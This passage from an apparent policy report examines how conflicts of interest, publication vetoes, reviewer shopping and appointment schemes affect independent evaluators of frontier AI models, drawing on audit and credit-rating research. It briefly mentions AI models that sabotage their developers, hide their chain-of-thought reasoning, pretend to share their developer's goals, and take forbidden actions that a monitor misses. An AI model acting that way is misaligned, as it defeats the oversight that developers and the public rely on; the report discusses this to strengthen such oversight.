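| Comment period | Nothing permanently, but it can delay the report | The full report, unless the reviewer chooses to change it |

A developer's veto over publication hides much more when readers don't know that a review took place. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw. Developers commission reviews of 200 models, including 60 of the flawed ones, and the reviewers find every flaw. The developers then block all 60 critical reports and, to protect real secrets, 14 of the 140 favourable ones.

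A missing report is strong evidence of a problem if readers know that the model was reviewed, because 60 of the 74 blocked reports (81%) are critical. Without that knowledge, readers can't distinguish those 74 models from the 800 that nobody reviewed. Of these 874 models, 34% are flawed, barely more than the 30% of all models. Announcing each review before it starts would therefore make a veto much less useful to a developer that wants to hide a flaw.

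One advantage of a developer's veto over publication is that the reviewer may be more candid, because the developer has less reason to punish criticism it can keep private. If private criticism reduced the chance of renewal by only 10 percentage points, the cost of candour in the running example would fall from $400,000 to $100,000. The developer might learn more from a private report, but users and governments would learn nothing from it. Producing a private report alongside a public one, as in METR's four-company study, keeps some of this advantage.

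A developer's right to redact a report can leave a conclusion in place but make it unconvincing. For example, a reviewer might write that a monitor missed 30 of 100 forbidden actions by the developer's agents. After redaction, the report might say only that the monitor "has significant weaknesses", so readers couldn't tell how often it failed. A right to explain the effect of redactions would let the reviewer add that it had measured the failure rate and considered it unacceptable, even if it couldn't give the figure.

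Comment periods leave the final decision with the reviewer, but they can delay a report and influence what it says. If a developer has 30 days to comment and launches the model after ten, people will start using it before they can read the report. The reviewer may also soften the report's wording to stay on good terms with the developer. METR and Redwood revised their report on the Hugging Face attack in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Publishing the developer's comments with the report would let readers see what the developer had asked for.

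A developer's control over publication can extend further than the name of its contractual right suggests. Transluce's agreement gives OpenAI a right to request redactions but no general veto, yet the ban on publishing results about internal-only models has the same effect as a veto for those models. Anthropic may influence what the first-tier reviewers write even if it approves all of it, because they know they need its approval.

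## Personal ties, recusal and disclosure

An evaluator who takes no fee from a developer and can publish freely may still have worked there, hope to work there or have close friends on its staff. These ties are personal, so a contract between the two organisations might not mention them. The auditing organisation can keep the affected person off the review (recusal) or tell readers about the tie (disclosure).

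### Former colleagues and shared offices

Many evaluators used to work for the companies they now evaluate. METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. METR has disclosed that its staff have social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a workspace with some of them.

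A past job can leave an auditor with shares, legal promises and loyalty to former colleagues. When Barnes left OpenAI, she signed a promise not to criticise the company. As far as she can recall, fear of a financial penalty never affected her decisions, but she thinks having signed probably had some effect, because she wanted AI companies to trust her with confidential information. She later sold her OpenAI shares to reduce the conflict of interest.

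An evaluator can sell shares in a developer more easily than they can give up a friendship with someone who works there. If they report that a safeguard is badly designed, they may be criticising a friend's work, but a friend might also tell them about a problem that a stranger would never hear about. METR's team at Anthropic works in the company's offices, so its members will probably make friends there even if they had none when they arrived.

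An auditor's staff can also end up reviewing work that they informally helped a developer with. In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by sabotaging its work or otherwise acting on their own. A few METR staff commented on early drafts as individuals before METR began its official review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) mentions this in a footnote but contains no statement on staff ties or conflicts of interest. Any commenter who also worked on the review would have been judging a report they had helped to improve.

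METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but it also questioned the company's claims. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's questions improved the report, though we can't know whether a team with no personal ties to Anthropic would have found more.

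### Critics and the shortage of experts

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that staff move too freely between AI companies, charities and evaluators for the evaluators to be independent. He looked at the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which organised the open letter on embedded evaluation. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight, was previously an adviser at OpenAI and a programme director at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, was a founding adviser to Transluce.

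Bak-Coleman asked how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, and people from the oil industry and its charities staffed the groups that checked them. Most would probably be suspicious, so the comparison is a strong argument about independence in appearance. It is a weaker one about independence in fact, because Bak-Coleman did not compare the evaluators' findings with those of anyone outside this network. He wrote that his concern was the structure rather than individuals' actions or intentions.

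Ties between reviewers also reduce the benefit of hiring several of them. Suppose two reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is 4%. If they trained together, use the same methods and trust the same people, that chance could be close to 20%. METR and Transluce are both assessing OpenAI, so it matters how differently they work, though we can infer little about that from one person's past role at both.

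The main reply to such criticism is that few people know enough to do this work. According to Clubic, Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how a test can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's goals. Many people who understand this learned it at an AI company or in a research group that works closely with one.

Suppose a reviewer has 12 qualified staff, of whom four used to work for the developer and another two have partners or close friends there. Excluding all six would leave enough people for a team the size of METR's at Anthropic, but nobody to check that team's work. The shortage of experts is therefore a good reason to tolerate some past jobs and friendships, but not to let evaluators keep shares in the developer or discuss a job with it during a review, since they can avoid both without losing any expertise.

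### Donors with a stake in a developer

In September 2026 Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, claimed that METR ultimately depended on a major Anthropic shareholder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. His post drew nearly 5 million views. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* described the claim but did not verify it.

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025. Forbes later estimated that the shares made up at most 0.8% of the company. A 0.8% stake would be worth about $7.7 billion at the $965 billion valuation Anthropic reached in May 2026. Moskovitz said the shares brought him no personal benefit.

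The link between this money and METR is much weaker. Bass said it ran through Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, and Coefficient Giving, which advises them on grants. METR names neither in its list of supporters, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds, so it does not rule out indirect support. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, also recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center in 2022, when METR was still a team there. Coefficient Giving's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive.

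If Moskovitz's money did support METR and a harsh report cut Anthropic's value by 10%, the donated shares could lose about $770 million. That is more than ten times the $71 million METR recently raised from all its donors. The loss would give the donor a reason to dislike the report, but it would put pressure on METR only if METR expected the donor to give less in response.

Recusal cannot resolve a donor conflict, because the donor's money supports everyone in the organisation. METR could reassure outsiders more effectively by publishing how much each large donor gives and whether that donor owns shares in AI developers.

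### Recusal at METR and Apollo

Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from its evaluation of that company. The rule is easy to apply, since someone either owns shares or doesn't. Apollo's published norms don't cover friendships, past employers or job offers, but they include only part of its internal policy, so Apollo may have unpublished rules on these.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy, quoted by Bak-Coleman, uses a broader test. Staff write down the details of any potential conflict and how the affected people contributed to the assessment. They then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust" in the assessment after reading those details. This test can cover close friendships and recent jobs as well as shares, and it closely matches the idea of independence in appearance.

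The weakness is that METR applies the test to itself. In the experiments by Moore and colleagues, people greatly underestimated how much their role had affected their judgement. METR's staff might similarly assume that a reasonable outsider would share their trust in a colleague. A panel of people with no ties to AI companies could make the decision instead.

METR promises to mitigate conflicts where possible and to disclose in its reports any that remain. A report with no disclosure could therefore mean that nobody had a conflict, that METR had dealt with one, or that METR did not think a conflict mattered. Since the test already requires METR to write down the details, it could publish a short version in every report. To protect staff privacy, it could leave out names and say, for example, that one of six evaluators has a close friend at the developer.

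Secrecy within a reviewing organization can make conflicts of interest harder to notice. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR sorts information, including information about its funding and relationships with AI companies, into six levels of confidentiality. Colleagues who don't know about a relationship can't point out that it creates a conflict, though there are good reasons to keep an unannounced project secret. To catch such conflicts, at least one person who does not work on any of the reviews would need to know about all of them.

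A manager who steps aside because of shares in a developer should also have no say in the replacement's pay or promotion.

### The prospect of a job with the developer

An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a personal reason to please it, even if the evaluator's organisation takes no money from it. Suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 a year and could earn $600,000 at the developer. If a harsh report cuts the chance of a job offer from 30% to 20%, and the job would last three years, the report costs the evaluator $120,000 in expected earnings. METR's ban on company donations does not reduce this cost.

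The best evidence comes from credit ratings. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia studied analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. They compared each analyst's ratings with those that other agencies gave the same companies. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings, which also became less informative about the companies' credit quality. They found no sign that these analysts inflated their ratings of other companies, so general leniency does not explain the result.

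The prospect of a better job can also make people work harder. In *The Job Rating Game* (2020), Kempf found that investment banks were more likely to hire accurate rating analysts, and that analysts became more accurate when they had a better chance of moving to a bank. An analyst might still favour one likely employer while building a reputation for accuracy in general. An AI developer that wants to hire good researchers might similarly admire an evaluator who finds a serious flaw, particularly in a rival's model.

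Audit regulators have tried to limit this kind of move. Under section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an accounting firm may not audit a listed company if one of the company's top executives or finance officers worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the current audit began. Auditors may still take these jobs, but their old firm must give up the client if they move too soon, so both the firm and the client have a reason to delay the move.

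The rule makes a quick move to a client less attractive and reduces the risk that auditors will go easy on a former colleague. Menon and Williams (2004), in *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals*, found larger unexplained accruals at companies that had a former partner of their audit firm as an executive or director. These companies may also differ from others in other ways, so the former partners did not necessarily cause the larger accruals.

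Copying section 206 in AI could backfire, because a developer could disqualify a strict reviewer by hiring the leader of its team. The developer would then choose from the few remaining reviewers, some of which might be more lenient. It would be safer for individual evaluators to agree not to join a developer for a year after reviewing it. Developers could also agree not to recruit them during that time. Evaluators might reasonably want higher pay in return for giving up some of the best-paid jobs in their field.

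Even this ban would not cover the much larger group of evaluators who might want to join a developer several years later. A longer ban would cover more of them but would also discourage skilled people from becoming evaluators. Reviewers could reduce the remaining risk by requiring staff to report job discussions immediately and by having their conclusions checked by a colleague who is not looking for a job.

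### Can disclosure make advice worse?

Disclosing a conflict takes little effort and leaves readers to decide how much to trust a report. However, readers may not know how far to adjust for the conflict, and people who have disclosed one may feel freer to let it influence their work.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants guessed how much money was in jars of coins they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers, who had a better look, gave them written suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the participants' guesses were accurate, while others earned more when they were high. The table gives average results to the nearest dollar.

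| What advisers earned more for | Did the guesser know? | Adviser's suggestion | Final guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | Yes | $16 | $14 |
| High guesses | No | $20 | $17 |
| High guesses | Yes | $24 | $18 |

Advisers suggested values about $4 higher when their conflict was disclosed than when it wasn't. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the increase, so their guesses were less accurate. Advisers may have exaggerated because they expected guessers to discount their advice, or because they thought the warning made exaggeration fair.

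The experiment involved strangers with little to lose, whereas METR publishes under its own name and needs people to believe its next report. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (2009), Church and Kuang found that disclosure made advice less biased when the people receiving it could also pay to punish their advisers. In the earlier model, disclosure could raise q, because readers who know about a conflict may examine a report more closely. Closer examination matters only if readers can check the evidence and the reviewer has something to lose.

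A disclosure requirement may do more good before a conflict arises than after. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers could accept or avoid a conflict of interest. Those who had to disclose conflicts were more likely to avoid them, apparently because they liked being able to tell people that they had none.

For AI reviewers, a disclosure rule is therefore most promising for ties that staff can still avoid, such as shares, side jobs and talks with a developer about employment. Nobody can undo a past job at OpenAI, so disclosing it mainly affects how readers interpret the report. The jar experiment gives little reason to think readers will adjust for such a tie by the right amount.

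### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a test of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but its contract with Epoch kept both facts secret. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with no more than 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised version of its paper.

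Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's role. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said six of them told her they did not know about its special access, and most of the six were not sure they would have taken part if they had known. The arrangement became widely known in January 2025 after a commenter criticised it on LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

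Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he personally believed OpenAI's score was legitimate but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had finished its own evaluation, according to TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025). Earlier disclosure would have let contributors decide whether to take part and given readers reason to be cautious about the score, but it would not have shown whether the score was too high.

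Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work. It also arranged to withhold the solutions to about 50 problems from OpenAI. This is a better safeguard because it lets Epoch test whether OpenAI's access affects the results. Suppose a model solves 60% of 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has seen, but only 40% of 50 equally difficult problems whose solutions were withheld. A gap this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, so Epoch would have good reason to suspect that access had inflated the score.

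In April 2025, Epoch tested the public release of o3, which solved about 10% of the problems. This does not show that OpenAI cheated in December, because OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, probably with more computing power, and Epoch used an updated set of problems.

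## Who appoints the reviewer

A developer can get a favourable report without putting pressure on anyone, by choosing the reviewer whose methods suit it. This is called reviewer shopping. Flat fees, recusal and disclosure do little to prevent it, because every reviewer involved may be honest and have no ties to the developer.

OpenAI and Anthropic each chose their own embedded evaluators in 2026. Nothing suggests that either company picked a reviewer for its leniency, and METR, which both chose, has a record of criticising developers. But neither company appears to have said which other reviewers it considered or why it rejected them.

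### How honest reviewers can give a biased result

Suppose a model can complete 30% of a set of dangerous tasks, and its developer has promised extra safeguards if a reviewer measures 25% or more. Three honest reviewers are available. Each can run only a limited number of tests, so their measurements vary around the true figure with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points.

If the measurements are normally distributed, any one reviewer has a 27% chance of measuring less than 25%. But if the developer can see early results from all three and ask only the most favourable reviewer for a final report, the developer has a 60% chance of avoiding the safeguards. The figure it publishes will average about 23%, even though no reviewer is biased.

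The developer doesn't need to see early results if the reviewers' methods differ in predictable ways:

| Reviewer | Method | Typical result for this model |
|---|---|---|
| A | Gives the model only one attempt at each task | 22% |
| B | Gives it several attempts | 30% |
| C | Also counts tasks that the model nearly finished | 38% |

A developer that has read these reviewers' earlier reports can hire A and expect to stay below 25%. If someone else drew the reviewer at random, the chance of drawing A would be one in three. If the developer could reject one name, it would reject C, and the chance would rise to one in two. If it could reject two, it could ensure that A was chosen every time.

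Shopping for a lenient auditor can also change the whole market. If developers keep hiring the more lenient auditor, it can expand while a stricter one runs out of money. Reviews then become more lenient on average, even if neither auditor softens its findings.

### Shopping and catering in credit ratings

Reviewers who notice that leniency wins contracts may start to offer it. Economists who study credit ratings call this catering, to distinguish it from shopping, in which a client picks the most favorable of several honest opinions.

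Becker and Milbourn found that ratings from S&P and Moody's rose as Fitch expanded. This looks more like catering than shopping, because both older agencies rated almost all American corporate bonds, so a company could rarely avoid either of them by hiring Fitch. Becker and Milbourn argued that competition had reduced the future profits that a good reputation protects.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, looked for both practices in collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by a pool of loans or bonds. They found that securities with the top rating from both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with it from only one agency. If issuers had only been shopping, the securities with two top ratings should have been safer, because two agencies would have honestly judged that they deserved them. The agencies had also raised ratings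 above what their own models supported when their competitor used more lenient assumptions.

The default rates alone are not conclusive, because issuers may have sought two ratings for different kinds of deal. But together with the upward adjustments, they are good evidence that the rating agencies catered to issuers.

Publishing every preliminary result would expose a developer that shopped around for a favourable reviewer, but not a reviewer that had softened its preliminary result to win the contract. Taking the choice of reviewer away from the developer addresses both problems, because a reviewer can no longer win the contract by being lenient.

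### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on taking away a company's choice of auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Private auditors visited each factory three times a year, measured its pollution and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

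Under the rules, auditors needed new certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

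Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator over two years. They took 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly selected about half of them for four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
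- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely auditors' readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

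The other factories kept choosing and paying their auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of these factories, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The table compares the two groups. "Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Factory chose its auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
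| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Auditors chosen by the factories reported that 93% of factories met the particulate limit, but back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. These auditors seem to have made up many of their readings, setting them low enough to comply but not so low that they would attract attention. Auditors who were instead assigned to factories were about 80% less likely to report a false pass, though some still did.

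In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked for both groups of factories. These firms reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so different auditors do not explain the improvement.

Factories with assigned auditors also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction was mainly in water pollution at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which usually threatened to close a factory or cut off its utilities only when pollution was many times the limit. A factory slightly above the limit therefore had little reason to act on an honest report.

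The size of this reduction is less certain than the change in reporting. Part of the reduction comes from a few very high readings at factories that chose their own auditors. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimated effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

### Which part of the reform worked?

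The researchers introduced assignment, central pay and back-checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They had too few factories to test each part separately, and they expected the parts to depend on one another:

- An assigned auditor on a flat fee could save money by staying at home and inventing the readings, unless someone might check them.
- Back-checks alone would leave auditors with a reason to be lenient, since factories would still decide whom to hire.
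- Higher pay alone would give auditors more money for the same false report.

In the earlier model, assignment and central pay remove the penalty for honest reporting, while back-checks make false reports more likely to be caught. If an auditor invented readings at ten factories, and each factory had an independent 20% chance of a back-check, the chance of at least one check would be 89%.

Two findings offer some evidence about the separate parts. Reported pollution at factories with assigned auditors rose sharply at the start of the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Auditors also reported more accurately after a recent back-check at a factory that had chosen them. Neither finding comes from a randomised comparison, so something else that changed at the same time could explain them.

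The old system was also unusually bad. Many auditors charged less than an honest audit cost, which left a lot of room for improvement. AI reviewers such as METR already do real work and publish critical findings, so assigning them might improve their reports much less.

The leaders of Gujarat's pollution regulator approved the reforms in 2012 but needed the court's consent, which took until 2015. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that auditors would be randomly assigned and have their work double-checked. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that four years later, Gujarat had introduced random assignment and fixed fees but still had no on-site back-checks. Officials were reading the audit reports themselves instead.

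No official would say why Gujarat adopted only part of the scheme. 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, suggests that the state lacked staff or money, or that existing auditors influenced the decision. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar schemes but changed nothing. The experiment never tested assignment and fixed fees without back-checks, so its results don't show how well Gujarat's partial version works.

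### From a chimney to a frontier model

Reviewing an AI model differs from measuring factory emissions in several ways that affect whether assignment would work.

| | Gujarat | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer measures | Concentrations of known pollutants, against legal limits | Abilities and behaviour that depend on the test, often against vague standards |
| Entry | The law requires factories to have an audit | The developer usually decides whom to admit |
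| Supply | 34 audit firms in the second year | A few dozen organisations worldwide, many of them specialised |
| Who can back-check | Engineering colleges that did not compete for the audits | Mostly other reviewers that want the same work |
| What follows a bad report | The regulator can close the factory | Usually the developer decides |

Access is the most serious obstacle to outside appointment. Even if a fund or a government assigned the reviewer, the developer would still control what the reviewer saw. A right to appoint reviewers would therefore need to come with a right to specified access.

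Back-checking a model is easier than back-checking emissions in one respect, because a developer can save the exact version that the first reviewer tested. Emissions change from day to day, so two accurate readings may differ. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the model tests, grade some of the transcripts again and compare the results. This would reveal invented data, careless grading and weak methods, but would be less useful for questions that depend mainly on judgement.

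The second team could even come from the same organisation if its job did not depend on winning clients. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study of a single rating agency in which the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a shared AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the reviewers. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In July 2025 they estimated this at $10 million to $50 million for each leading company, similar to what a large listed company pays its auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, rotate reviewers between developers and set requirements for them. Reviewers would have a protected way to report interference.

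This plan would use central payment, as in Gujarat, and take the choice of reviewer away from the developer, though it does not call for random assignment. It mentions the four-eyes principle, under which a second person checks important work, but has no equivalent of surprise back-checks or pay for accuracy. The fund could add both.

The fund could still depend on the developers. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, should bring together the first members and provide the initial funding. If five developers each gave $20 million a year and could leave at any time, one that left after a harsh report would cut the budget by 20%. The fund's managers might then avoid strict reviewers without any developer asking them to. Compulsory contributions and a board that the developers do not control would reduce this risk.

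Pooled funding, which Anthropic prefers, is also not enough if developers still choose their own evaluators. A company could pick reviewer A from the earlier example and have the fund pay.

### Government appointment

A government could test models itself or appoint private reviewers to do it. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies participate directly in the most safety-critical evaluations, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private reviewers under public oversight could handle security audits, governance audits and tests that need only a model's answers.

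Stein and colleagues expect reviewers appointed by a public body to be more independent than those a developer selects, because good work would win them the next appointment. However, public tendering is slow, which could be a serious problem when a developer wants to release a model in a few weeks. Public bodies in places as large as the United States or the European Union might also need hundreds of staff. These conclusions come from a comparison of industries that did not directly measure which arrangements worked best.

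Public testers can also overlook problems. Raji and colleagues describe how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested facial recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It began measuring them after outside researchers exposed the problem, and found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. If a government appointed every reviewer, it could leave nobody free to investigate problems it had overlooked.

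Political control is a further risk. A government that wants its companies to beat foreign competitors might appoint lenient reviewers, and a government in a dispute with a developer might appoint hostile ones. Drawing names at random from a published list would make both harder, although officials could still influence who got onto the list. Independent reviewers would provide some protection if they kept the right to test released models.

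### Insurers that bear the loss

An insurer that must pay for accidents has a reason to choose a reviewer that finds problems. The accounting scholar Joshua Ronen applied this idea to company accounts in *Post-Enron Reform* (2002). Under his proposal, a company would buy insurance against investors' losses from misleading accounts. The insurer would assess the company and quote a premium, and shareholders would vote on how much cover to buy. The insurer would then choose and pay the auditor, and the cover would take effect only if the auditor approved the accounts.

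The company would also publish its insurance cover and premium. Investors could read an unusually high premium as a warning about the company's accounts, so managers would have a reason to improve them. Companies do not appear to have adopted the scheme, so there is no record of how well it works.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* similarly argues that AI developers should be required to carry liability insurance. It argues that proposals to license private reviewers usually keep the central conflict of interest, since developers would still choose and pay their reviewers.

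Suppose an insurer charges a developer $10 million a year for $1 billion of cover. If the chance of an accident that uses up the full cover is 0.5% a year, the insurer can expect to pay $5 million a year in claims. If the true chance is 3%, it can expect to pay $30 million a year and lose money. A strict reviewer that discovered the higher risk would be worth far more to the insurer than the review cost.

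The developer would still choose its insurer, however, and the cheapest quote may come from an insurer that has underestimated the risk. In ordinary insurance, claims soon reveal this mistake. Here, even if the true chance of a claim were 3% a year, the insurer would have a 74% chance of going ten years without one, and could believe throughout that its lenient reviewer was right.

The cap on cover also gives the insurer less reason to care about very large accidents. In an accident that caused $50 billion of damage, it would pay only 2% of the total. Koivula and Tlaie think insurers could encourage careful reviews by charging less to developers that undergo them. But they warn that AI accidents could cause global damage, unlike the more local accidents that car insurers cover, and that insurance would need strong liability laws to work. If nobody could sue the developer, the insurer would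 have little to lose. Insurance therefore suits common, measurable harms better than rare catastrophes.

### The vigilant-incentives model

Bova et al. (2024) argue in *Both eyes open* that a government scheme that paid only the reviewers who caught unsafe developers would fail. They use a mathematical model with a government, auditors and AI companies.

In the model, each auditor decides whether to invest in good methods. A high-quality auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time but earns 1 unit less than a low-quality one, which never catches anything. The government cannot tell them apart. Companies can, and they decide how to behave after seeing which kind they face. The model compares two ways for the government to pay:

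- **Bounties** go to auditors that catch unsafe behaviour. Bova et al. call these adversarial incentives.
- **Vigilant incentives** go to every auditor, but the government takes the money back if it finds that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour.

With a payment of 1.2 units, auditors can expect the following profits:

| How companies behave | Bounty, high-quality auditor | Bounty, low-quality auditor | Vigilant, high-quality auditor | Vigilant, low-quality auditor |
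|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only when the auditor is high-quality | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

A bounty scheme pays auditors for catching unsafe companies. A good auditor deters companies from behaving unsafely, so it has nobody to catch and loses money on its investment. Auditors therefore stop investing, and companies become unsafe again. A vigilant payment rewards a good auditor for deterring unsafe behaviour, even if it never catches anyone.

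Vigilant incentives work imperfectly even in the model. Once every company is safe, a low-quality auditor earns 1.2 units and a high-quality one only 0.2, so auditors have a reason to grow careless, and some companies then take risks again. A larger payment keeps more auditors careful, but it can slow companies whose products pose little risk.

The scheme depends on the government discovering what auditors missed. If it never checks, a careless auditor keeps the money. Bova et al. accept that governments would themselves need to monitor AI companies, and back-checks could provide part of that monitoring. Gujarat's accuracy pay has one advantage over this scheme. It was meant to reward readings that matched the back-checks, while vigilant incentives penalise missed problems but not false alarms.

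The main simulations include 50 AI companies and 50 auditors. The benefits were weaker with about ten AI companies, which is closer to the number at the frontier. The model also leaves out capture and matches companies with auditors, so it provides little evidence about auditor shopping. Bova et al. acknowledge that a company could offer an auditor more for its approval than the government pays for its vigilance. The result is a good argument against relying on bounties, but it does not show that paying auditors for vigilance would work with a handful of very rich developers.

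### Objections to assigned reviewers

Cost is probably the weakest objection. If a review costs $600,000 and a back-check repeats a fifth of the work, the total might be about $720,000, plus the second team's start-up costs. One developer's contribution of $10 million to the pooled fund could pay for about 13 reviews with back-checks. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300, though the benefit figure depends on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution.

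A random draw could assign reviewers who lack the right expertise, such as a team of biologists sent to investigate whether a model sabotages its developer's code. The fund could hold a separate draw for each kind of risk, but some fields might have only two or three qualified reviewers, and conflicts of interest could exclude one of them. For work that needs a lot of preparation, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year.

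With so few reviewers, developers would keep getting the same ones. Assigning reviewers would still help, because a developer could not drop a reviewer for writing a harsh report. It would not stop reviewers from hoping for jobs at the developer or needing free computing from it.

Assignment has also struggled to win political support. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no third-party audit market in which anyone but the audited party hired the auditor. The United States had come close to creating one for credit ratings. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have set up a board to assign an agency to rate each new structured security, such as a bundle of home loans. Issuers could still have bought additional ratings, but could not have chosen the agency that gave the first.

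The final Dodd-Frank Act weakened the plan. Section 939F required the SEC to study the idea and then set up an assignment system by rule, but only as it judged "necessary or appropriate", and set no deadline for the rule. The SEC's staff published their study in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion, which the SEC held in May 2013. The SEC adopted other rules for rating agencies in 2014 but never created the board.

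The SEC does not seem to have formally rejected the idea of assigning rating agencies. Critics had warned that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that investors might treat an assigned rating as government-approved. The wording of the Act let the SEC leave these disputes unresolved. A law on AI reviewers could avoid the same outcome by naming the body that will assign them and setting a deadline for it to start.

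## Independence rules and the inspection of auditors

Three American states have safety laws for the most advanced AI models, but only Illinois requires independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The audits start in 2028. California has passed rules for auditors but doesn't require developers to hire one. These laws and several voluntary standards restrict some conflicts of interest, but none clearly provides for routine checks on auditors' work. American financial auditors have faced such checks for more than 20 years.

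### What the rules cover

The Illinois bill, SB 315, is now law as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). California enacted two bills on 9 September 2026. *AB 1405* creates a public register of AI auditors (CalMatters, 2026). Under *SB 813*, the state will also designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations" (CalMatters, 2026).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027. It asks large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks but does not require an audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The table also includes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the White House accord.

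| Rule | Start | Pay | Shares | Other business | Who chooses the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | 2028 | May not depend on the results | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No specific rule | The developer |
| California AB 1405 | 2029 | Reasonable pay allowed, with no specific ban on contingent fees | Banned if likely to impair independence | Banned if likely to impair independence, and auditors may not assess their own work | No rule |
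| California SB 813 | Criteria due by January 2028 | Market rates, not dependent on the results | General duty to manage financial conflicts | General duty to manage conflicts | No rule |
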